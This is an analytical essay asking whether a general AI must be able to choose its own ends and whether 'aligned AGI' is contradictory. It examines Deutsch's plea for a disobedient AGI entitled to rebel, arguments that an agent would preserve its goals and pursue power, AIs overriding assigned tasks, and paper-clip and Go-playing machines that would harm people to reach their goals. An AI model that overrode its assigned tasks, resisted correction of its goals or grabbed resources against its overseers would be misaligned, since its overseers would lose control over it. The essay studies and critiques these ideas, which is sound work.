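# Does genuine generality require an AI to choose its own ends?

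## The argument, its premises and its terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system with roughly the breadth of competence that people have, rather than one that does a single job, such as playing chess. AI alignment means making an AI system's goals or conduct accord with what people intend or value. Most alignment researchers take for granted that one system could be both general and aligned. Engineers would build a machine able to do whatever people can do with their minds and would also decide what it works towards.

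Some philosophers, physicists, biologists and AI researchers argue that an AI that takes its ends from its makers cannot be fully general, however many tasks it can perform. They say that a mind can choose its own ends and that such a system cannot, so "aligned AGI" is a contradiction in terms. The physicist David Deutsch gave the best-known version of this argument in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019). The editor of the book containing the essay introduced it as a plea to leave an AGI "free to conjecture", and added that several other contributors would consider this dangerous.

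The dispute is less hypothetical than it was in 2019. When OpenAI released its Astra model on 3 September 2026, it said that AGI may have arrived, or be close. George Musser noted in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026) that AGI arrived several years ago by some older definitions. By others, current systems still lack essential faculties, and the ability to choose one's own ends may be one of these.

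### Goals, and who sets them

Suppose a charity founds a laboratory to develop a malaria vaccine and puts an AI assistant in charge. The vaccine is the assistant's end, or goal. An end is a state of affairs, or sometimes an activity, that an agent acts to bring about. The assistant orders reagents, recruits a parasitologist and later gives up one line of work for another. These are instrumental goals, or subgoals, which it pursues because they serve the vaccine. The vaccine is its final goal, which it pursues for its own sake. It is also an installed goal, because the charity and the developers gave it to the assistant.

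Goal-pursuit is finding and carrying out means to a goal that is already fixed, which can take a great deal of invention. Goal-setting is adopting, revising or dropping goals, including final ones. Suppose that in the fifth year the assistant sends the charity a memo saying that the laboratory should stop work on the vaccine and study how parasites evade the immune system. If its reason is that this is a faster way to get a vaccine, it is still engaged in goal-pursuit. If its reason is that the charity really wants fewer deaths and this research would prevent more of them, it has interpreted its instructions generously but is still serving someone else's purpose. It has set itself a new final goal only if it now values knowledge of parasites for its own sake. The memo might read much the same in all three cases, so the difference can be hard to see from outside. The assistant could also propose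 a goal without adopting it, by sending the memo and continuing to work on the vaccine until the charity replied.

*The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026), a framework for measuring self-directed behaviour in AI systems, has five levels of goal formation. At level one, a system carries out the single task in its prompt. At level two, it splits an assigned goal into steps from a template. At level three, it adapts its subgoals as it goes but keeps the assigned objective. Only at level four does it set final goals, generating long-term objectives independently of any prompt. At level five, it defines its own core purpose and overrides assigned tasks that conflict with it. But a system could define its own purpose without overriding its assigned tasks. An assistant might form its own view of what the laboratory is for and still do the work the charity gave it, as plenty of human employees do.

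Engineers and philosophers also mean different things by autonomy. In *Fully Autonomous AI* (2020), the philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig points out that people in AI and robotics generally use the word for a machine's ability to operate without human guidance, and assume that the machine has a fixed goal by which to judge its actions. The laboratory assistant has this weak autonomy if nobody needs to tell it which reagent to order next. Full autonomy, the sense that philosophers inherited from Kant, is the ability to decide one's own final goals or principles. The assistant would have it only if it could decide what the laboratory was for. Yamada (2025), in *Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence*, makes the same distinction between "weak" and "strong" autonomy and classes many current AI systems as weakly autonomous. But *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment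 and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) uses "full autonomy" for a system that performs all its tasks without oversight or control. An unsupervised assistant could meet that definition even if it never worked on anything but the vaccine.

### The argument in steps

With these terms the argument runs as follows.

1. A general intelligence can do whatever a mind can do.
2. Minds can set their own final goals.
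3. A system whose goals others have installed cannot set its own final goals.
4. So a system with installed goals is not a general intelligence.
5. To align an AI system is to install goals in it.
6. So an aligned general intelligence is a contradiction.

The conclusion follows if each word keeps one meaning from beginning to end. Several of them are liable to shift.

The opening premise resembles a common definition of AGI. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has described AGI as a system able to do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do", a definition listed in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026). But a task normally comes with its aim already set. "Develop a vaccine" is a task, but it is much less clear that "decide if vaccines are worth developing" is one in Hassabis's sense. Someone who takes "do" to mean "perform tasks"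 can therefore accept the premise while denying that it covers goal-setting. The same paper rejects humans as the standard for generality, arguing that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way. If that is right, the fact that people can do something does not show that generality requires it.

Deutsch states a strong version of the premise about minds. In remarks that The Decoder reported in *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, he described human thinking as "primarily about choosing motivations" and not about translating motivations into actions. *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) describes a weaker version, in which human goals emerge from biological drives, social pressures and the elaboration of earlier goals. Goals can emerge in all these ways without anyone choosing them, as happens with hunger.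 The argument depends on the stronger version, because if goals only had to originate inside the system, a random-number generator inside the assistant would be enough for it to set its own ends.

Premise 3 seems the most open to objection. Where a goal came from doesn't settle whether an agent can now change it. Parents may raise a child to take over the family firm, and the child may take up music at thirty. Similarly, the charity might install the vaccine goal in an assistant that later drops it. The premise therefore holds only for installed goals that the system cannot revise. If the premise is restricted to such goals, step 5 must also change, so that aligning a system means giving it goals it cannot revise. This is narrower than the ordinary sense of alignment, which covers conduct as well as goals. In the ordinary sense, an assistant that had chosen its own ends but reliably respected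 the charity's wishes in its laboratory might count as aligned without any installed final goal.

Minai (2025), in *Position Paper*, holds that building powerful AGI agents is in principle "fundamentally inconsistent" with complete alignment or near-total human control. But he thinks "bounded alignment" is achievable, meaning behaviour that almost everyone it affects will find acceptable almost all of the time. This is roughly what people expect of well-behaved humans and trained animals.

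### Three readings of the central claim

Step 4 relies on the claim that generality requires self-chosen ends. People who make this claim may be defining "generality", reporting that systems perform worse without self-chosen ends, or predicting what general systems will do. Each needs a different kind of support.

On the definitional reading, the power to set final goals is part of what "general intelligence" means. Segerdahl (2022), discussing Totschnig's article on a research-ethics blog at Uppsala University, puts the idea this way: "Truly human-equivalent AI would have full autonomy." The vaccine assistant would then lack general intelligence even if it ran the laboratory better than any human director, and a defender of this reading would not need to find a task at which it failed. The defender would need a reason to use the term this way, for instance that including goal-setting makes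 the concept more useful or brings it closer to what people have always meant by a mind. Experiments cannot supply that reason. Segerdahl is uneasy about the usual appeal to human likeness. He thinks the discussion follows a norm against projecting the wrong human self-image onto future AI, and he asks whether projecting the right one is a sensible aim at all.

On the competence reading, a system that cannot revise its final goals will do worse at some of the things a general intelligence should be able to do. A defender might hold, for example, that the assistant will miss discoveries because it cannot give up the vaccine as its goal. To support this reading, a defender would need a class of tasks at which systems with fixed final goals fail, and grounds for blaming the fixed goals instead of, say, a poor memory. Bakshi offers a suitable test, under which a property counts as a requirement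 of general intelligence only if a system without it would fall short across some non-trivial class of domains. Bakshi includes "intrinsic goal formation" in a list of twenty-three requirements, but it is one of seventeen offered as candidates that still need fuller investigation.

Minai argues that even a robot waiter or nursing-home attendant would need creativity, imagination, lifelong learning and the self-motivation to pursue goals that it generates internally. Without them, he writes, it would keep making bad choices and constantly need instruction or approval. This is plausible, but in Minai's own account the human user may specify the ultimate goal while the agent comes up with the subgoals and the means. His examples are good evidence that a useful agent must generate instrumental goals, but they give no reason to think that it must be able to abandon the ultimate goal a user has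 set.

On the predictive reading, any general system will sooner or later revise the goals its makers gave it. Minai also makes a cautious version of this claim. The values an agent starts with could change as it learns from a complex environment, and its "factory settings" for good behaviour could disappear over time "by dilution or by deliberate choice". Anyone defending the stronger claim has to identify a mechanism by which general competence always leads to a change of goals, since one general system that kept its goals permanently would be a counterexample. Dilution also differs from deliberate choice. If new learning gradually overwrites the assistant's concern for the vaccine, its goals have changed but it has not set them. Widespread drift would therefore support the prediction without showing whether such systems can choose their ends.

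Only the definitional reading makes "aligned AGI" a contradiction in terms. If installed goals make a system less competent, a large enough loss could rule out aligned AGI in practice, but a small one would only make aligned systems slightly less productive. And if general systems do eventually revise their goals, a system could still be both general and aligned for a time. When a system with installed goals succeeds at something people had thought beyond such systems, the competence reading loses support but the definitional one does not. People who defend the competence reading may therefore be tempted to switch to the definitional one, without saying so, when the evidence turns against them.

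### What definitions of AGI include

Researchers disagree about whether an AGI must choose its own goals, so their definitions do not settle the definitional reading. Calderonio (2025), in *The Start Button Problem*, compares five definitions and finds apparent overall agreement on what an AGI should look like. That is fair as far as achieving varied goals is concerned. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's 2007 definition, for instance, is based on an agent's ability to achieve goals in many environments, wherever the goals come from. But Roli and colleagues (2022) require a truly general AI to identify and refine its own goals with no human involved, a condition found in none of the other four definitions. Minai similarly defines general intelligence as an autonomous agent's ability to exploit its environment "on its own behalf" in almost every situation it meets, which excludes an assistant that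 works solely on the charity's behalf.

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and they don't require it to set its own goals. They use the psychology of human intelligence testing to divide this versatility into ten equally weighted abilities, such as reasoning, working memory and visual processing. GPT-4 scored 27% overall and GPT-5 scored 57%, losing the most marks on long-term memory storage, where it scored zero. They test planning, which they treat as the ability to devise a sequence of actions towards "a specific goal", but they don't test the ability to choose that goal. The vaccine assistant could therefore score 100% without ever questioning the vaccine. They also describe "self-sustaining AI", which can operate indefinitely, acquire resources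 and defend its existence, as a separate kind of system that might arrive before or after AGI.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate generality and goal complexity on separate scales. A system at the top of the goal complexity scale can generate its own goal structures without limit, while one at the top of the generality scale can carry out all human cognitive tasks. Waymo's self-driving car and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools are both at level four for goal complexity, but the car is at level two for generality and Claude is at level three. The separation is not clean, however, because Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also remark, when discussing generality, that more general agents can set and pursue their own objectives. The levels of their generality scale do not include this condition.

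Definitions of AGI often leave unclear whether a system must set its own goals. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, graded five families of definition on how explicitly they require, exclude or grade autonomous goal-setting, marking them down only for vagueness and not for the position they took. Only Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI", which grades autonomy separately from performance and generality, earned the top mark. The definition from Hendrycks and colleagues, OpenAI's charter and François Chollet's account of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills got middling marks because a reader has to infer their position. The popular idea that AGI is whatever beats people at most cognitive tasks came last. Aguilera Briones expects that no amount of evidence about capabilities will settle disagreements about AGI by itself, since the rival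 definitions reflect different views of what is worth counting.

Bakshi considers the need for internally generated goals one of the field's most disputed questions, partly because a system with lasting goals of its own making would pose a different kind of alignment problem. Bakshi provisionally defines general intelligence as the capacity to acquire and use competence in any domain, given enough time and information. The definition does not mention goal-setting, which Bakshi introduces only later as something such competence might require, so whether it does has to be investigated. This is difficult because, as Bakshi acknowledges, human beings are the only general intelligence available for study. They have wide competence and also question their purposes, but a sample of one cannot show whether the competence depends on the questioning.

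## Deutsch's case that a general mind must be free to change its objectives

Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, draws his views on AI mostly from the philosopher Karl Popper. Popper held that scientists guess at explanations and then look for what is wrong with the guesses, rather than extracting theories from data. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch extends this account from science to all thinking, and from theories to goals.

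### From guesses to goals

Deutsch begins with an example of learning by copying, in which one of our distant ancestors watches an elder cut a groove in a piece of wood and pack it with dry kindling. To copy such a complicated procedure, the watcher has to understand what the elder is trying to achieve and how each action contributes. The elder's purpose isn't visible, so the watcher has to guess it, and most first guesses are wrong. Learning therefore requires conjecture to supply new ideas and criticism to remove bad ones. Deutsch thinks that Bayesian updating, the standard rule for adjusting confidence in hypotheses as evidence comes in, is not enough, because it can only choose among or fine-tune existing guesses. He reserves the word "thinking" for processes that can create explanations, and he holds that AGI researchers should be trying to build such processes.

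Deutsch then describes the quest for understanding as a search through a space of ideas far too large to examine one by one. He concludes that this search has no predetermined objective because, as Popper argued, there is no criterion of truth, meaning no test that certifies an explanation as true or even as probably true. A person hunting for a lost key, by contrast, knows what would count as finding it. In TNO's *David Deutsch on the development and application of AI* (2022), an interview for a Dutch research organisation, he similarly said that nobody can specify an AGI's behaviour beforehand, "because if you could specify it, you'd already have the answer". For Deutsch, objectives are therefore "ideas like any others", which a thinker creates during the search and keeps improving.

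Deutsch argues that a general mind must be able to reach any idea, and that objectives are ideas. If its makers put some objectives out of its reach, it is no longer fully general. He also holds that there should be no way to prove from an AGI's initial state, without running it, what it will never think, a condition that would alarm most safety engineers.

The step from explanations to objectives is weaker than it looks, because people can specify a question without being able to specify its answer in advance. The charity in the malaria example has no idea what a working vaccine will contain, yet it can tell its assistant to find one. Deutsch has a partial reply, since he told TNO that an AGI must also answer "questions we didn't even know to ask". Discoveries often begin when someone drops the original question for a better one. But the better question can still serve the original goal,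 as when the assistant studies parasites to get a vaccine sooner. To show that the final goal must also be open to change, Deutsch needs more than the absence of a criterion of truth.

### Refusing to play chess

Deutsch's main example is chess. A chess program has the fixed goal of reaching checkmate or, failing that, a draw. It cannot examine every possible continuation. According to Deutsch, every improvement since Alan Turing's first design in 1948 has come from narrowing the program's search to the lines of play likely to lead to that goal. He considers this a good way to build a chess program but the wrong way to build an AGI. An AGI could learn to win at chess, but it could also decline to play, give up a winning line halfway through for a more interesting one, or invent a new game. The chess program cannot consider these options because its designers left out the capacity to do so.

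Introductory books on computing sometimes describe the computer as a Totally Obedient Moron. Deutsch says that AGI researchers should aim for the opposite, a "Disobedient Autonomous Thinking Application", or DATA. He admits that disobedience is hard to test, and imagines a school that makes it a compulsory subject. In Naval's podcast interview *The Deutsch Files I*, he recalled ordering ChatGPT to disobey him. He said it tried to obey without understanding what he wanted. His other interviewer, Brett Hall, suggested that a chatbot that refused to chat might well be an AGI, and that its makers would throw it away as a failed program. They probably would, and they would nearly always be right, because broken programs also fail to do as they are told, and a refusal is only interesting if the system has a reason for it.

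Deutsch also objects to shackling an AGI on moral grounds. He thinks that building one that cannot help playing chess would be as wrong as raising a child who cannot choose a path in life, and that such an AGI, like any slave, would be entitled to rebel. This objection is hard to reconcile with the idea that an aligned AGI is a contradiction in terms. In his view, only a thinking being is a person and only a person can be a slave, so a shackled AGI must still be an AGI. He also writes of "enslaved" AGIs that could exist and do harm. His essay therefore better supports the claim that a general mind with forced goals is possible but would think less well than a free one.

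### Does a forced purpose damage creativity?

That claim is an empirical prediction. Deutsch writes that the more a person's creativity is forced into "a monomaniacal channel", the worse they become at overcoming unforeseen difficulties. For familiar work, though, he thinks single-mindedness is an advantage. He told TNO that guide dogs do their job better than a human would, because a human is less dedicated and eventually makes a mistake. In *David Deutsch*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he accepted that a nearly blank neural network might teach itself to win at chess. But he said that no system short of an AGI could have had the idea that a smartphone would be worth making when most people thought it wouldn't work.

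Deutsch also uses the prediction to argue against fearing an AGI with a single goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described a superintelligent machine that turns the planet into paper clips because making them is its only goal. Deutsch replies that a mind restricted so narrowly would be bad at solving the problems in its way. If he is wrong, such an AGI could be as resourceful as one free to change its goals, and this reason for not fearing it would no longer hold.

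Deutsch's evidence comes from prehistory. For hundreds of thousands of years people had the mental capacity to innovate, yet their technology hardly changed within any one lifetime. Deutsch attributes this to communities that trained children so thoroughly in conformity that as adults they could not even aspire to anything new. This is one hypothesis among several. Deutsch mentions the writer Matt Ridley's emphasis on population size, but thinks size was never the biggest factor and cites ancient Athens, a small city, as an example.

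Even if Deutsch has the history right, it is poor evidence about fixed goals, because the communities he describes suppressed new methods along with new purposes. A herdsman who dreads all novelty will not try a better fence, even though it would serve the purpose his elders gave him. The malaria assistant, by contrast, may try any method as long as it is pursuing a vaccine. Its makers also may not have had to suppress any rival ambitions in it, whereas the elders had to suppress the many ideas children already had.

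A forced goal is also different from a narrow one. In *The Deutsch Files I*, Deutsch speaks sympathetically of Vincent van Gogh, who turned down a job in an art gallery because he wanted to paint, and of a mathematician who might want nothing except a log cabin and his work. He thinks that pushing such a mathematician into an ordinary social life would make his mathematics worse. He evidently thinks a narrow goal does no harm if the person has chosen it. A fair test of his prediction would therefore compare two equally capable systems with the same narrow goal, one that chose the goal and one that was given it, and see which coped better with surprises.

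That pair of systems would be hard to build, but Deutsch has also made a forecast that is easier to check. He told Naval, speaking of chatbots, that "if they prove the Riemann conjecture, then I'm wrong". *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) reports that the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved it in November 2026 with the help of Anthropic's Claude.

### Altman's test

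In September 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed a test for AGI to Deutsch. A future model, GPT-8, would pass if it solved quantum gravity, the problem of reconciling quantum theory with Einstein's theory of gravity, and could tell the story of how it did so, including "why it decided to work on that" (Windows Central, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI...*). Deutsch agreed, saying "I think it would, yes" (SlashGear, *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*).

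Deutsch was replying to Altman when he said that human thinking is mainly about choosing motivations. The Decoder also quotes him as saying that we know people are general intelligences "by telling their story". He drew a comparison with science, which in his view starts with seeing a problem rather than collecting data.

This is a change of emphasis from the 2019 essay, in which thinking is the creation of explanations and a thinker revises its objectives as it creates them. In the reply to Altman, choosing the motivation has become the main part of thinking. Altman's imaginary model does both, so Deutsch's "yes" leaves open which he considers essential. It would be more revealing to ask him about a model that solved quantum gravity because a physicist asked it to, since that model would have created a deep explanation without choosing its motivation. Deutsch could predict that this will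 never happen, and experience might refute him. Or he could say that it would not be thinking, which would make choosing the motivation part of his definition of the word.

The model's story would also be weaker evidence than its theory. Physicists could criticise the theory and might eventually test it. But a model trained on human writing could produce a touching account of becoming fascinated by quantum gravity whether or not it had happened. To find out, someone would have to look at how the work began.

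### Considering an objective and being moved by it

A larger gap in Deutsch's argument is that a mind can understand an objective without wanting it. A historian can work out what a crusader was after, and predict what he would do next, without wishing to capture Jerusalem. In the same way, the malaria assistant could describe a laboratory devoted to parasites for their own sake, set out the best arguments for founding one, and go back to work on the vaccine. It would have access to every idea about what laboratories are for, but some of those ideas would not motivate it.

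If a general mind must have the whole space of ideas open to it, then it must be able to consider any objective. Deutsch argues for the stronger conclusion that it must be able to adopt any objective. The chess example obscures the difference because a chess program can do neither. The difference would be clearer in a system that could invent new games, discuss their merits, and explain why a grandmaster might prefer a beautiful line to a winning one, but that always played to win. Such a system could have every idea that Deutsch says a chess program lacks, and it would differ from his AGI only in how it acted.

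Some of Deutsch's remarks suggest that a mind is general if it can consider any idea, whether or not it wants to act on it. In Naval's *The Deutsch Files III* (2024) he explains what makes human minds universal: "We can get to any idea. And criticize it". He imagines an aeronautical engineer who wonders on the drive to work if wings should be made of paper. The engineer can see what is wrong with the idea without building the aeroplane, or even wanting to. Deutsch also told Patel that Brett Hall will never speak Mandarin because he will never want to enough, although nothing in his brain prevents him from learning it. Deutsch doesn't think this makes Hall's mind less general, so it is not obvious why a lack of desire should make an AI less general.

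Deutsch could answer that Hall might come to want Mandarin if his circumstances changed, while an AI with a fixed goal could not. He mentions relatives who had to migrate and quickly learned languages they had never wanted to speak. But they learned because they needed to, and an agent with a fixed final goal can do the same. The malaria assistant, for example, would learn Mandarin if the best parasitologists published in it.

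Deutsch has a better answer in the essay, where he says that an AGI must itself choose which ideas to contemplate, using its own objectives. A mind's goals do affect which ideas it explores. An assistant that cared only about malaria could in principle think about medieval music but might never do so, and would miss whatever it might have found there. How much a fixed goal limits exploration depends on the goal. A system that wants only to win at chess has little reason to study anything else, whereas one that wants to end a disease has reasons to study chemistry, economics and mosquito behaviour. So Deutsch's answer reduces to the prediction about impaired creativity, and it can't show that a mind with a fixed final goal falls short of generality by definition.

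### Criticism needs a standard

Deutsch says that a thinker changes its objectives and also improves them, by criticising them. Criticising something means finding that it falls short. A scientific theory can fall short by predicting something that doesn't happen, but an objective makes no predictions. The assistant might complain that the vaccine project is too slow, but only because it cares how many people die in the meantime, or that the project is dull, but only because it values interesting work. In each case it judges the objective by something else it already cares about. If it judges every objective by the number of lives saved, then saving lives is its final goal, and its criticism has only changed its subgoals.

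Deutsch could reply that no standard is beyond criticism. Popper thought that science can do without a criterion of truth. Scientists test one theory by taking others for granted, and they may later test those too. Deutsch recommends much the same approach to life. When Naval asked what principles he lives by, he said "certainly not principles", and explained that he prefers to fix problems where he sees them rather than work from the ground up. An agent could treat its objectives the same way. It might use its concern for lives to criticise the vaccine project this year, and next year doubt that counting lives is the right way to measure the harm disease does to people.

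This meets part of the objection, because it shows that an agent could criticise its objectives without having one fixed standard for judging all the others, just as a sailor can replace any plank of a boat at sea while standing on the rest. But the agent cannot have chosen its first standards by criticism, because it had nothing to criticise them with. People get theirs from their genes and upbringing. An AGI would get its first standards from its makers, and Deutsch accepts something like this when he compares creating an AGI to raising a child. His complaint is then only against installed goals that a system cannot revise.

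The reply also leaves it unclear why the revised objectives should be better. Aeroplanes with paper wings crash whatever their designers value, so designs can be tested against something other than rival designs. There may be no equivalent test for objectives. Two agents that started with different concerns could each remove every inconsistency and factual mistake, yet end up with different final goals and find no further fault in their own. Deutsch would probably reply that at least one of them was still missing something, since he told Naval that "all evils are due to lack of knowledge". That can be true only if there are facts about what is worth wanting, which a mind could get wrong as it can get physics wrong. The essay's references to improving objectives assume that such facts exist, but it contains no argument for them.

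## The case that understanding the world leads to revising one's goals

Deutsch says that a thinker improves its objectives by criticising them, but he does not explain how learning more about the world could show that an objective is bad. Totschnig tries to explain this in *Fully Autonomous AI*. He argues against Nick Bostrom, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and other writers on the dangers of AI, who hold that a rational agent will keep its final goal however much it learns.

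### Why an agent might never change its final goal

Totschnig calls their reasoning the finality argument. It starts from the premise that a rational agent needs a well-defined final goal, because without one it would do nothing or act arbitrarily. The agent judges every possible action by that goal, including the action of changing it. If the malaria assistant stopped wanting a vaccine, a vaccine would become less likely, so the assistant has a reason to keep wanting one. Totschnig also gives a shorter version, in which only a higher goal could justify changing the final goal, and by definition there is no higher goal.

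The argument is still current. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) discusses preserving final goals as something that, like staying alive, would help an agent achieve almost any goal. People who accept the argument fear that Bostrom's paper-clip machine would never stop making paper clips, but also hope that an AI built to serve humanity would never stop serving it.

An obvious objection to the finality argument is that people change their final goals. Someone may devote years to a political cause and then give it up for family. Defenders of the argument reply that evolution left the human mind untidy, with no truly final goal, and that engineers can build a tidier mind. In *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2014) was less ready to call changing goals a flaw. He noted that people often change their goals as they grow wiser, and saw hints that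 the tendency increases with intelligence. Totschnig agrees, but concedes that humans are the only intelligent agents we know well and that their habits may not be typical.

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, raise a different objection to the finality argument. Instrumental rationality requires an agent to take the means to its goals. They argue that an agent does nothing irrational by neglecting a goal it has dropped, because it no longer has that goal. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, a critic replied with the case of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. If she decides not to press it, she is irrational when she makes that decision, because she is giving up the means to a blue wall while she still wants one.

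Marian's case is convincing if she cares on the first day how the wall ends up. Another participant in the discussion put the point in symbols. Let V₀ be the agent's present values, Vₜ its values at a later time t, and sₜ the state of the world at that time. An agent that maximises the expected sum of V₀(sₜ) judges the whole future by its present values, so it will normally protect them. An agent that maximises the expected sum of Vₜ(sₜ) judges each moment by the values it will have then, so it would like to give itself goals that are very easy to satisfy. The finality argument describes the first agent well, but it does not show that every intelligent agent must be built that way. Southan said in the discussion that any other reasons for expecting an AI to keep its goals would need assumptions beyond instrumental rationality.

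### What counts as a paper clip

Totschnig's own objection is that the finality argument treats what an agent believes and what it wants as separate matters. He thinks beliefs affect goals in two ways, and he introduces one with a puzzle from Petersen's *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016). An AI that wants as many paper clips as possible has to decide what counts as one. Staples might count, or clips 20 nanometres long, or clips too flimsy to use without snapping. Suppose the AI is about to turn all the world's paper, and everyone who might want to clip it, into objects shaped like paper clips. Nobody could use these objects to hold paper together. If the AI concludes that they would therefore not be paper clips, it has no reason to make them, and it will leave at least some paper and some people alone.

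Engineers might avoid the puzzle by specifying an alloy, a shape and a range of sizes without mentioning the object's purpose. Petersen thinks this might work, and that an AI with such a simple goal could still be very dangerous. Totschnig thinks it would only postpone the difficulty, because technical terms depend on scientific theories. For example, scientists define the metre as the distance light travels through a vacuum in a certain fraction of a second. If physicists discovered that their ideas about light or time were confused, a goal that mentioned metres would need reinterpreting or might turn out to be meaningless.

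He compares this to receiving instructions today that mention the aether, phlogiston or vital force. If we took the words as their authors understood them, nobody could carry out the instructions. We could instead ask what the authors would have wanted if they had known what we know, and try to do that. Bostrom himself allows that an AI might go through the equivalent of scientific revolutions and find that its earlier thinking about values was confused.

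The word "malaria" comes from the Italian for "bad air", which doctors blamed for the disease until late in the nineteenth century. Suppose that in 1850 a charity had told its assistant to rid a town of the bad air that causes fever. When the assistant learned that mosquitoes spread the disease, it could have reported that the task was impossible, or it could have started draining the ponds where they breed. Draining the ponds would have been a sensible reading of its instructions, but hardly a new purpose, because the assistant would still have been following the charity's wishes and had not chosen to follow them.

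Totschnig nevertheless says that an AI that reinterprets its goal is "for all practical purposes" exercising full autonomy, because nobody can predict how a superhuman AI will come to see the world, or therefore how it will interpret its instructions. But an AI can be unpredictable without choosing its goal. A chess program's moves often surprise the people who wrote it, yet it doesn't choose whether to play to win. An AI could also reinterpret its goal while trying its best to get the meaning right.

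His argument is stronger where there is no right meaning to find. The engineers who asked for paper clips probably never considered a world without paper, so their wishes and the dictionary may not determine whether a useless clip counts. The AI would then have to decide, and the vaguer the goal, the more it would have to decide. Bostrom and others accept that nobody can specify "serving humanity" precisely, and that an AI would have to learn what it means. An AI with a goal like that might decide much of what the goal was, even though its makers had installed it.

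### Whether a goal is valid

Totschnig's second argument, which he calls "incontrovertible", concerns whether a goal is worth pursuing at all. He argues that a general intelligence would understand that a goal gets its authority from some value it is supposed to further, and that a goal with no such support is "irrelevant and moot". Such an intelligence would therefore adopt only goals that seemed valid in light of the values it recognised. The malaria assistant would ask why anyone should want a vaccine, and it would stop working on one if it found no good answer.

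How a general AI would act instead depends on where values come from. Totschnig distinguishes four accounts. Values may belong to the objective world, or they may come from reason itself (as Kant thought), from evolution, or from an individual's own will. He argued in an earlier article that on each account, we should expect a general AI to change its original goal once it finds values in the source that account describes.

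Revision is most plausible if values are objective or supplied by reason, because an intelligent agent might then discover that its goal conflicts with them. It is less plausible if values come from the process that produced the agent or from the agent's own will. An AI that looked for values in that process would find its training and its makers' intentions, which might confirm the goal it already had. If it consulted its own will, it might still want to make paper clips. Revision is possible in either case, but Totschnig gives little reason to expect it.

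The argument also has a gap before the four accounts come in. Totschnig treats a goal as something like a claim, which a thinker should give up if it lacks support. In the finality argument, a goal is just what the agent acts to bring about, and an agent can act without thinking its goal is justified. People eat when they are hungry without first deciding whether hunger is justified. If an agent does judge its goals by a higher value, the finality argument applies to that value instead.

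*Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), illustrates the gap between correcting beliefs and revising goals with an AI that wants to bake cheesecakes 300 metres tall. If the AI keeps making wrong predictions about biology experiments, it has a reason to correct them, because accurate predictions help with almost any goal. Noticing that it is working towards giant cheesecakes gives it no similar reason to change its goal, because that work leads to what it wants. On this view, the AI is no more trapped by its preference than people are by loving their families.

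The comparison is fair. A father may learn that parental love exists because it helped his ancestors' genes spread. He may even accept that no impartial argument could justify caring more about his daughter than about other people's children. He will almost certainly still love her, and few people would think him less intelligent for it.

### Two meanings of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, also doubt that a general intelligence would keep a bad goal. They examine what they take to be the standard argument that AI could destroy humanity, which has two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that an agent could have almost any final goal however intelligent it was.

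Müller and Cannon think both premises are true if "intelligence" means something different in each. An AI would need general intelligence, meaning human intelligence to a greater degree, to escape human control. But the orthogonality thesis holds for instrumental intelligence, which is skill in finding means to a given goal. The argument is invalid because it uses "intelligence" in these two senses.

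Müller and Cannon illustrate the problem with a chess computer imagined by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. Its goal is to play as well as possible. It works out that it needs electricity and more computing power, and it may conclude that killing everyone is the safest way to win. To reach these conclusions, it has to think about much more than the chessboard, so Müller and Cannon ask why it would stop before asking if chess matters. They then imagine AlphaGo+++, a superintelligent successor to a program that plays the board game Go. On the standard picture, it can realise that it will lose if someone turns it off, but not that some things are more important than winning at Go, a distinction they find arbitrary.

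A defender of the standard argument could say that a superintelligent AI would be unable to reflect on its goals, would be able to but wouldn't, might reflect without ever revising them, or might revise them without acting on the new ones. Müller and Cannon reject all four replies because human beings sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly. This shows that a general intelligence can do these things, but not that every general intelligence will, and the orthogonality thesis requires only that some would not.

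Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, agrees with Müller and Cannon on two of the replies. A superintelligence could certainly reflect on its goals, since by definition it can do whatever human minds can do. It would also act on any goals it had revised, because an AI's goals are simply what it acts to achieve. He leaves open how often it would reflect on its final goal, which may depend on its design. But he thinks it would rarely revise that goal, because it would use the goal to judge the alternatives. An AI that wonders whether to preserve ecosystems instead of making paper clips would compare the two by the number of paper clips that would result.

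He allows exceptions. Suppose a more powerful AI captures the paper-clip maker and orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If it refuses, its captor will destroy it and every paper clip it can find. If it obeys, its captor will build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paper clips. The paper-clip maker gives up its final goal because that will produce more paper clips. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes other strategic cases. In all these cases the agent changes its final goal to serve the old one, so they don't support Totschnig's idea that it would come to see the old goal as invalid.

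Häggström answers the question about AlphaGo+++ by distinguishing the ability to consider a thought from the ability to conclude that it is true. A superintelligence can consider the idea that the moon is made of green cheese, but it is too intelligent to believe it. It might also agree that killing all humans would break the Ten Commandments, and reply that it cares about Go and not about the Ten Commandments. On this account, the machine can consider any thought, so Müller and Cannon's arbitrary line disappears.

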